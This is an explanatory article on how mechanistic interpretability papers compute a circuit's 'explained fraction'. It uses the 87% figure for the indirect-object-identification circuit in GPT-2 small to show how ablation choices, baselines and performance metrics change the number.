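# What "the circuit explains 87% of performance" means in mechanistic interpretability

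## How a circuit's explained fraction is computed

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. They often look for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that they claim carries out a particular task. Papers on circuits usually report a percentage, as in "the circuit explains 87% of performance". To calculate it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the task, and divide its score by the whole network's score. How closely the circuit's performance matches the whole network's is called faithfulness, and the circuit's explained fraction is its faithfulness expressed as a percentage of the whole network's performance.

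Researchers use the explained fraction to judge circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls recovered performance the best-known dimension of circuit quality. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts a set of parts as a circuit only if it scores at least 85%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses 85%, to pick the smallest adequate circuit in each of four language models, and *GKnow* (2026) uses a lower threshold of 80%.

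The 87% figure comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is now tiny and old, but *CircuitKIT* (2026) still describes the paper's task as the most-replicated one in circuit discovery, so it is the natural example to examine.

### The parts of a transformer

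GPT-2 small, like most language models since, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that the model's twelve layers add to in sequence.

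Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one (how strongly the head "attends" to it), then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP processes each position separately. Layer norms between these parts rescale the numbers.

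What makes this architecture convenient to study is that everything adds up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after any layer as the embedding plus the sum of all that the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. For the twelve layers of GPT-2 small that gives

$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

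with the layer norms left out for simplicity. So a researcher can take out one term, put another value in its place, and let the rest of the model carry on.

At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of 3.56 means one token is about 35 times as probable as the other.

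### Circuits, complements and ablation

A model's computational graph represents the model as parts (nodes) and the connections that carry one part's output to another (edges). A node can be a whole MLP, an attention head or a single neuron, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim performs a given task, and its complement is the rest of the graph.

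A circuit can't run by itself. A head in the tenth layer takes its input from a stream that dozens of earlier parts have written to, and that input would be meaningless without their contributions. Researchers therefore run the full model and replace the output of each part outside the circuit with a value that carries no information about the prompt. This is called ablation, or "knockout" by Wang and colleagues.

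Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over a set of prompts called the reference distribution. They had tried zero ablation, which replaces each output with zero, but found the results noisy. They suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. A third option, resample ablation, inserts the output from one other prompt. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever stays constant. If a head always outputs a name, for example, the average no longer identifies which name, but it keeps the information that the output is a name.

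### The indirect object identification circuit

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Each name or word is one token long, so that positions line up across sentences.

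Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The 87% figure is based on the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The model's average logit difference is 3.56.

Wang and colleagues claim that the model finds the answer with a three-step algorithm. It identifies the names that have appeared (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. To find the heads responsible, they first tested which heads' direct contributions to the logits mattered, by swapping in each head's output from a sentence with other names. They then looked for the heads that fed those heads, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

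| Class | Heads | Active at | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | the token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | the second "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | produce the same signal by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | the last token | steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
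| Name Mover | 3 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | the last token | push down the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | the last token | take over the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

Which heads belong to this circuit is partly a judgement call. An earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28 heads in the seven classes. In the final version, Wang and colleagues kept eight Backup Name Movers because their effects were above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

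### From 3.56 to 87%

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues needed the average activation of every head they were going to ablate. They could not average over the IOI sentences, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. The averages would still contain the information that a name occurs twice, which would give the model back a useful part of the answer.

They solved this with a second set of prompts, the ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". No name repeats, and no single answer is right. They averaged within each template because the fifth token might be a verb in one template and a name in another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later re-examined the measurement in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and reported that the averages rest on only about seven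 ABC examples per template.

The test runs the model on an IOI sentence and replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its ABC average at every position. Each of the 26 heads in the circuit keeps its real output only at the positions where it matters according to the circuit, and is replaced with its ABC average elsewhere. For example, a Duplicate Token head keeps its real output only at the second "John". The rest of the model runs normally, and the test records the logit difference and averages it over many IOI sentences.

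Write $F(M)$ for the intact model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ for the average with the complement ablated. Wang and colleagues give $F(M) = 3.56$ and a gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ of 0.46. The circuit therefore scores about 3.10, and

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87$$

The published measure is an absolute gap, so a circuit that overshot the model's score and reached 4.02 would get the same result. We know that this circuit fell short only because Wang and colleagues add that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. An appendix table in the same paper lists the circuit's score before and after the removal of individual heads, and the first row implies a score of 2.62 for the complete circuit. That would make the explained fraction 74%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

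Performance here means logit difference, so a circuit can score higher than the intact model. In the same table, removing the two Negative Name Movers from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the intact model's, because those heads push the output away from the correct answer.

### What the ablation left alone

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, layer norms and embeddings intact in all their main experiments. The score of 3.10 and the resulting 87% therefore come from the 26 heads together with all twelve MLPs, which run as usual on whatever input reaches them.

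This is a fair way to test how the model routes information, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. The task is mostly about getting "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end. If every other head is fixed at its ABC average, only the 26 circuit heads can carry the relevant facts about the names between positions.

The model still needs its MLPs for this task, though. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues ablated all MLPs after the first layer, and the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Ablating only the first MLP had a similar effect. "26 heads explain 87%" therefore omits the condition that the MLPs were left intact. Similar conditions still appear in recent work such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which tests a circuit of MLP neurons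 while leaving all attention heads, and every MLP neuron before layer 16, unmodified.

The metric also compares only two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The intact model gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. If the ablation made "the" more likely than either name but left the difference between the two names' logits the same, the explained fraction would not change.

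### Five choices in one number

Computing an explained fraction requires at least five choices: how to measure performance, what to replace the ablated activations with, which parts to ablate, which prompts to use, and which scores count as 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues divide the decisions about ablation into six choices. They compared the methods of seven earlier works and found that no two made the same six choices. When they varied some of these choices for the IOI circuit, its score changed considerably.

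Recent papers compute faithfulness in very different ways. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) works with one prompt at a time, such as "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", to which the intact model answers "eat" with probability 0.98. It removes individual neurons by setting them to zero and measures the probability of that one token. Of 15 further examples, 14 reach a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons. These scores are not comparable to the 87%, which measures a gap between two names over a whole population of sentences and comes from removing a different kind of part and substituting a different kind of value.

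The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of parts. On a prompt with the average logit difference, the intact model's odds of "Mary" over "John" are about 35 to 1. The circuit's logit difference of 3.10 gives odds of about 22 to 1. In the same ablation, the circuit therefore keeps 87% of the logit difference and 63% of the odds.

Researchers also choose whether to average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* computes a faithfulness score for each pair of prompts and then averages the scores. The two methods agree only in special cases, since a prompt on which the intact model has a very small logit difference can produce a very large ratio.

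Then there are the endpoints. In the IOI calculation 100% is the intact model's 3.56, and 0% is a logit difference of zero, where the model has no average preference between the names. Nobody has to show that a model with all its heads ablated would actually land on zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) handles this by measuring the empty-circuit score, the value $F(\emptyset)$ that remains when every part that could be ablated is ablated, and subtracting it from both halves of the fraction:

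$$\frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}$$

The two formulas give the same answer if the empty circuit scores zero. Otherwise they differ, and a reader who sees only "87%" cannot tell which formula produced it.

### Percentages that look similar

The phrase "explains 87%" is easily confused with the statistical term "variance explained" (R²). R² depends on how well predictions match individual cases. An explained fraction of the IOI kind compares two averages, so it can be high even when the circuit is wrong on individual prompts. For example, if the intact model has logit differences of 2 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit has 5 and 2, both average 3.5 and the explained fraction is 100%. But the squared errors add up to 18, while the squared deviations of the model's values from their mean add up to 4.5. R² is therefore 1 − 18/4.5 = −3, which means the circuit predicts the individual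 values worse than a constant equal to their mean would.

Specialists also blur the difference between recovered performance and explained variance. In their survey, Barez and colleagues properly define unexplained variance for methods that reconstruct a model's internal activations. But they also write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance", even though the scores they define for circuits measure recovered performance and involve no variance.

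The explained fraction also doesn't measure how much of the model the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues report that the IOI circuit makes up 1.1% of the pairs of heads and token positions in GPT-2 small. That share depends on what one counts, since the circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. *GKnow* looks for circuits that recover at least 80% of performance in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It measures size in edges, and a circuit of 10,000 edges is less than 1% of the total.

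The 87% figure also doesn't mean that researchers understand 87% of the algorithm, because the calculation uses only a list of heads and positions, not the descriptions in the right-hand column of the table. Relabeling the Name Movers as "verb detectors" and rerunning the test would give 87% again. The evidence for the roles comes from other experiments, such as checks on where each head attends and whether it copies the names it attends to. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition heads or the effect of the MLPs.

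Papers use different terms for these measures. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, so a lower number is better. Miller and colleagues call the percentage "logit difference recovered". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities stray from the model's, so a perfect circuit scores 0. It uses "sufficiency" for the accuracy of the circuit running alone.

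Papers use "completeness" even less consistently. Wang and colleagues use it for a further test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They added it because a faithful circuit can still miss parts that the model uses. *Sparse Transformer* and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* use the term for the performance that remains after the circuit is removed, which is ideally 0. Barez and colleagues use it for the amount of behaviour that the identified parts account for, which is close to what most people would call an explained fraction. Their survey lists "loss recovery", a ratio defined for reconstructed activations, under completeness, and recommends loss or behaviour recovery as a completeness check for circuits too. It lists the plain ratio behind the 87% under causal validity, as a "sufficiency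 score".

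## What 0% and 100% stand for

When a paper reports the percentage of performance a circuit explains, 100% is the intact model's score. Researchers agree less about what should count as 0%, and changing that baseline changes the percentage even if the circuit stays the same.

The plain ratio behind the 87%, $F(C)/F(M)$, puts 0% at a raw score of zero. This is the simplest choice and it suits a logit difference, but zero is not a natural baseline for other measures. Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly and its circuit answers 50%. The plain ratio is 67%, but random guessing, which gets 25% right, would score 33%. Measured from the guessing level, the circuit recovers 25 of the model's 50 percentage points, or half.

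The formula that subtracts the empty-circuit score goes back to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which studied how a small model, Pythia-70M, matches verbs to their subjects. The paper describes the empty-circuit score as the model's "prior" performance, meaning what it achieves with information about the task but none about the particular sentence. A circuit gets credit only for what it adds to that. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same formula because it gives the values 0 and 1 a definite meaning.

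*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) subtracts a baseline and rescales the scores so that it can compare circuits across tasks whose metrics have different ranges. Its zero point is the intact model's score on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the clue to the original answer. An empty circuit gets the same score if every replacement activation comes from that corrupted prompt.

Scores on the subtracted scale can look poor compared with 87%. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examine most closely scores 21%, because they limited it to 86 nodes so that people could label every one.

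A third formula, "% loss recovered", comes from a method called causal scrubbing. Its zero point is different enough to need a worked example.

### Moving the zero point

The IOI circuit falls 0.46 short of the intact model wherever the zero point is. The subtracted formula divides this shortfall by the distance between the empty circuit and the intact model:

$$\frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)} = 1 - \frac{0.46}{3.56 - F(\emptyset)}$$

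When the empty circuit scores worse, the scale from 0% to 100% covers a wider range of scores, so the same shortfall is a smaller percentage. The table shows the formula's results for some invented empty-circuit scores, with a useless circuit for comparison.

| Invented empty-circuit score | IOI circuit (logit difference 3.10) | Circuit that favours neither name (logit difference 0) |
|---|---|---|
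| 1.0 | 82% | −39% |
| 0 | 87% | 0% |
| −1.0 | 90% | 22% |
| −3.56 | 94% | 50% |

The last row is less far-fetched than it looks. Mueller and colleagues take their replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt, and they do this in order to push the model towards the opposite answer. Suppose the counterfactual prompt swaps the roles of Mary and John. If every activation comes from it, the model is simply answering the swapped prompt, and it will prefer "John" by about 3.56. On that scale a circuit that can't tell the two names apart gets half marks. (In a real experiment, new replacement activations would also change the circuit's own score. The table holds it at 3.10 to isolate the effect of the endpoint.)

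The real empty-circuit score for the 87% would arguably be close to zero, in which case the figure stands. If all 144 attention heads are fixed at their ABC averages, no information about the names in a particular sentence, such as Mary and John, can reach the last token. The model may still give some names higher probability than others, but the sentences assign names to roles at random, so those differences should cancel over many sentences.

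This argument relies on details of the IOI experiment, such as the random names and the averages over ABC prompts. It would fail for a multiple-choice test where the model tends to pick option A and A is correct more often than the other options.

### Scores above 100% and below 0%

These formulas can give results below 0% or above 100%. Miller and colleagues explain that on the plain ratio, a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, and a score above 100% means that it separates the names by more than the intact model does. On the subtracted ratio, a negative score normally means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

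*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) points out that the intact model's performance depends on a balance between heads that help and heads that hinder, so a circuit that leaves out the hindering heads can score above 100%. This is why the IOI circuit scores 114% without its Negative Name Movers.

A circuit that scores 114% overshoots the model's logit difference, so it isn't a better description of the model than one that scores 87%. The intact model contains something that lowers the logit difference, and the circuit leaves it out. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about the IOI circuit, writing that scores above 100% or below 0% would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in it.

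Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the parts that improve performance, and the other is to find every part that affects it, for better or worse. A higher score is always better only for the first goal, so they split the measure in two. One version rewards high scores without limit, while the other penalises distance from 100% in either direction. "The circuit explains 87% of performance" sounds like a claim about the second goal, but the plain ratio behind it works like the first version.

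Extreme scores also arise when the two endpoints are close together. Miller and colleagues found single IOI prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that account for a model's answer to one question, and they give three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

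| Question | Intact model | Model on corrupted question (0%) | Circuit | Subtracted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% |

(The printed values give slightly different ratios, presumably because of rounding.)

On the first question, the model slightly favors the wrong option, while the circuit slightly favors the correct one. The circuit scores 215% because the 0% and 100% endpoints are only 0.12 apart.

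On the second question, the model does better with the corrupted version than with the real one, so the 0% mark is above the 100% mark. The circuit does worse than the model, which puts it past the 100% mark, at 132%. The circuit has about 250,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, so being too small is unlikely to explain this result.

Published circuits can have such scores too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation, and reported circuits with a faithfulness of 0.20 for one kind of sentence and 3.48 for another. The paper interprets 3.48 as a logit difference "over 300% higher" than the full model's, but 3.48 times as much is 248% higher. The formula also subtracts a baseline, so the score means that the circuit's logit difference is 3.48 times as far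 from the baseline as the full model's. That doesn't by itself give the ratio of the two logit differences.

Negative scores are not rare either. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the subtracted ratio and says it typically keeps faithfulness between 0 and 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports several exceptions on the IOI task in GPT-2. It used an automatic search to build circuits containing 5% of the model's edges for seven sets of IOI-style prompts. Three of the seven circuits scored below zero even on the kind of prompt they were built from. The lowest score was −0.85, for sentences with three people, and the highest was only 0.40.

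Wu and Barez propose a measure that can't leave the range. In the notation used here it is

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{F(M) - F(C)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

with the model's score on the corrupted question as $F(\emptyset)$. Overshooting now costs as much as undershooting. If the empty circuit scores zero, the IOI circuit keeps its 87%, while the version without Negative Name Movers drops from 114% to 86%.

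However, the new measure doesn't distinguish between bad cases. Questions 1 and 3 in the table both score 0, although in question 1 the circuit makes a small change to a near-tie, and in question 3 it loses an answer to which the model gave a probability close to 1. Mueller and colleagues left their own measures unbounded for similar reasons, because it is hard to know in advance how good or bad a circuit's score can get, and a fixed limit discards information. The bounded measure also still divides by the distance to the zero point, so a very bad empty circuit inflates its scores just as much.

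### An explanation worse than a constant guess

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what the parts of a model compute. It swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis says that the swap should not matter, and then checks how much worse the model gets. Its inventors measured this with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over many examples. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Their score is

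$$\text{\% loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are left unchanged but shuffled against the correct labels. This is a sensible enough choice for 0%, because the aim was to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. Someone with no idea why could still propose that its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, and that hypothesis scores exactly 0%.

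The randomized loss of a confident model is much higher than the loss of a calibrated guess with no information, because a guesser can hedge, while shuffled outputs are often confidently wrong. The inventors acknowledged that it is higher. They also cautioned that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and called it an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

One of their test cases shows how much this matters. The model was a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". On random test strings, 26% of them balanced, it had an accuracy of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0003.

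Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30. The shuffled labels differed from the model's predictions on about 39% of the strings, so the loss on those strings must have averaged about 11 nats. A loss of 11 nats means the model gave the shuffled label a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

The researchers' hypothesis was that the model combines two checks. Some heads test whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. Another head tests whether, counting from the right-hand end, the opening parentheses ever outnumber the closing ones. When they scrubbed the model according to a detailed version of the whole hypothesis, its loss was 1.22:

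$$\frac{1.22 - 4.30}{0.0003 - 4.30} \approx 72\%$$

That sounds like most of an explanation. But now consider a "model" that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of balanced. Its loss is

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

which is less than half of 1.22. On the loss-recovered scale this constant guess scores (4.30 − 0.573)/4.30, or about 87%. (That it matches the IOI figure is a coincidence.) Any hypothesis that scored below 87% in this experiment made worse predictions than a constant.

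One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment under the published results, saying that a rock would have done better. The comment gives the final score as 80% in one sentence and 72% in another. The calculation above shows that the loss of 1.22 corresponds to 72%. A score of 80% would mean a loss of about 0.86, which is still higher than the rock's.

In the same comment, the researcher defended the result on the grounds that the original model is extremely confident and scrubbing keeps the spread of its outputs, so every mistake is penalized heavily. The researcher expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would make it do much better than a constant, and conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison. A reader replied that nobody should be expected to care about worse-than-rock numbers without very extensive justification.

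The defence is plausible, and another experiment in the series gives it some support. When only part of the hypothesis was tested, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess. Yet its accuracy was 87%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So a scrubbed model can carry information about the strings and still have a very bad loss. But the reader also has a point, because "72% of the loss recovered" reveals none of this, and a very bad zero point makes almost any hypothesis look good.

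### Converting loss into compute

The same problem is more serious for language models, where most of the distance between a random guess and a good prediction is easy to cover. A reviewer of the IOI work illustrated this with made-up but realistic numbers. Say that random performance is a loss of 10 nats, the model reaches 2.1, and the circuit reaches 2.6. Then the recovered share is

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} = \frac{7.4}{7.9} \approx 93.7\%$$

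But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6 nats. An explanation of "93.7%" of the performance could therefore completely miss an ability that only the largest models have.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The usual test replaces the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much the model's loss rises. Setting the stream to zero raises the loss so much that even very poor reconstructions score well when zeroing is the 0% mark. The paper instead proposed measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the model using the reconstruction. For an autoencoder with 16 million features inside GPT-4, this was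 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which suggests a much worse reconstruction than a recovered-loss percentage in the nineties does.

A recent use of the idea comes from work on removing capabilities from models, a different problem from finding circuits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. To put a number on the difference, it trained four models with between 34 million and 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and fitted a curve of the form $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $L$ is the loss and $C$ here stands for training compute. Turning the curve around gives the compute that a given loss is worth:

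$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{model}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{circuit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The circuit in the reviewer's example is worth about 1.4% of the model's compute with an invented exponent of $\beta = 0.05$, and about 12% with $\beta = 0.1$. The conversion removes the arbitrary zero point, but its result depends heavily on the exponent, which researchers can only find by training a series of models. The conversion also depends on the text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* fitted a separate curve for each of its three evaluation sets.

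The IOI circuit's 87% probably can't be restated this way, because the conversion needs a score that improves steadily with compute, and performance on the IOI task doesn't seem to. When Mueller and colleagues had four models complete IOI sentences, GPT-2 small got 92% right, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) 99%, Gemma-2 (2 billion) 83%, and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) 71%. The models come from different families, so this isn't a clean test of size, but the results give no obvious curve for converting a logit difference of 3.10 into compute.

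## How the choice of performance metric changes the figure

An explained fraction compares a circuit's score with the full model's, and researchers can score a language model's output in several ways. Each metric uses only part of the output, so the same circuit can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers must also combine thousands of per-prompt scores into one number, and how they do this can change the figure just as much.

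### What each metric measures

The 87% figure uses the logit difference, which compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

The probability of the correct answer depends on every token, but only through their total. It falls by the same amount whether the lost probability goes to "John" or to "the". Some papers subtract the probability of the wrong answer to get a probability difference, which always lies between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference where raw logits can mislead. It also suits tasks with many right answers. In the greater-than task, for example, a model completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", and any ending above 32 is right. The score adds up the probabilities of all the right endings and subtracts those of the wrong ones:

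$$\sum_{y > 32} p(y) - \sum_{y \le 32} p(y)$$

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follows the usual convention of measuring performance by logit difference when there is one right and one wrong token, and by probability difference otherwise.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, often out of a short list of candidates. It doesn't measure how far the right answer is ahead of the others. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every IOI prompt would be 100% accurate while keeping only 3% of the model's logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which also studies IOI, argues that logit difference is a better guide to an intervention's success than the share of answers that flip. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous metrics for exploring a model, but accepts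 accuracy for confirming a finding, because people in some sense care about whether the model gets the question right.

The loss depends only on the correct answer's probability, so it too ignores where the remaining probability goes.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no correct answer at all. It compares the intact model's probabilities $p_M$ with the circuit's probabilities $p_C$ over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

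$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \ln \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 only if the circuit reproduces the model's whole output distribution, including the parts that have nothing to do with the task. But it doesn't show whether a mismatch affects the answer or an irrelevant word.

The table applies these metrics to one IOI prompt. The intact model's numbers are close to GPT-2 small's averages and the two circuits are invented. (For the KL divergence, the other tokens keep their proportions to one another.)

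| | Intact model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 49% | 24.5% | 49% |
| Probability of "John" | 1.4% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| All other tokens | 49.6% | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.56 (100%) | 1.61 (45%) |
| Probability difference | 0.476 | 0.238 (50%) | 0.392 (82%) |
| Right name ranked above wrong one | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss, in nats | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
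| KL divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Circuit A keeps all of the logit difference but only half the probability of "Mary", while Circuit B keeps all of that probability but less than half the logit difference. Which circuit is better depends on whether the task is to choose between two names or to say "Mary". Someone who helped with the IOI paper's responses to peer reviewers later recalled that an early version defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", and that a critical reviewer got the definition corrected.

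Equal changes in a token's logit can also produce very different changes in its probability. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. If the token starts at 50%, its probability rises to 88%, but if it starts at 99%, it rises by less than one percentage point. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) raises the same problem with log-probabilities. Going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats, although the log-odds rise by about 9.2. A component can therefore have a large effect on the logits but barely change either metric when the model is already confident.

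KL divergence is also prone to rounding errors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* left it out of its main results because Pythia-160M sometimes gave tokens a probability of exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the scores researchers use to choose a circuit's edges were unreliable below about $10^{-6}$ and sometimes negative, which is mathematically impossible. The errors barely affect the ranking of the most important edges, but they can change which minor edges get into the circuit.

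### When metrics disagree

The metric can affect which parts of a model researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this with activation patching. They ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted IOI prompt, with "Mary" in place of the second "John", and restored one head's activation from the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if the effect of restoring it on the score was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads.

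They detected both Negative Name Movers, the heads that push the correct name down, when they used logit difference, but missed one when they used probability. On the corrupted prompt, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. When they corrupted the prompt with three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability, though they still could using logit difference.

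Removing certain heads from the IOI circuit raises its explained fraction from 87% to 114%, so a researcher who selected heads using probability as the metric could get a very different figure.

Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored MLP outputs at different tokens of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and calculated the ratio of the total effect at its last token to the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. With random noise instead, it was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so the choice of metric changed which position appeared to matter more.

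Some researchers recommend logit difference, partly because it isn't affected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, and they don't think such a head belongs in the IOI circuit. That's reasonable if the question is how the model chooses between Mary and John. But a high score then doesn't show that the circuit explains why the model outputs a name at all.

Those 2023 experiments test single parts, but there is now a much starker example involving a whole circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the published IOI circuit with mean ablation on new prompts. The circuit scored 95.6% on logit difference after they subtracted the empty-circuit score. They then checked whether the circuit picks the same name as the intact model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

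The circuit agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but made the same mistake on only 15.2% of the prompts the model got wrong.

GPT-2 small makes few errors on this task (884 in 100,000 prompts), so they hardly affect an average. A rule that always picks the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts, even though it contains no information about GPT-2 small. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8%, slightly less often than the rule does.

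Part of the gap could arise because models tend to err when they score the two names almost equally, where any small disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close. This narrowed the gap in several multiple-choice settings, but on IOI a gap remained for every circuit they tested.

Circuits optimised for KL divergence can also miss most of the model's errors. Edge Pruning, an automatic search method, uses KL divergence to train a circuit to match the model's full output distribution. With resample ablation, its IOI circuits scored 100% on logit difference but reproduced only 17.6% of the model's errors.

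Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, provide some evidence that reporting several metrics helps less than one might hope. They scored pairs of equally large circuits on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, then checked on new prompts which circuit gave the intact model's answers more often (or, on the greater-than task, correct answers). For circuits from four search methods on four language-model tasks, each metric favoured the worse circuit in 16% to 18% of pairs under resample ablation. Across three kinds of ablation, all three metrics favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%.

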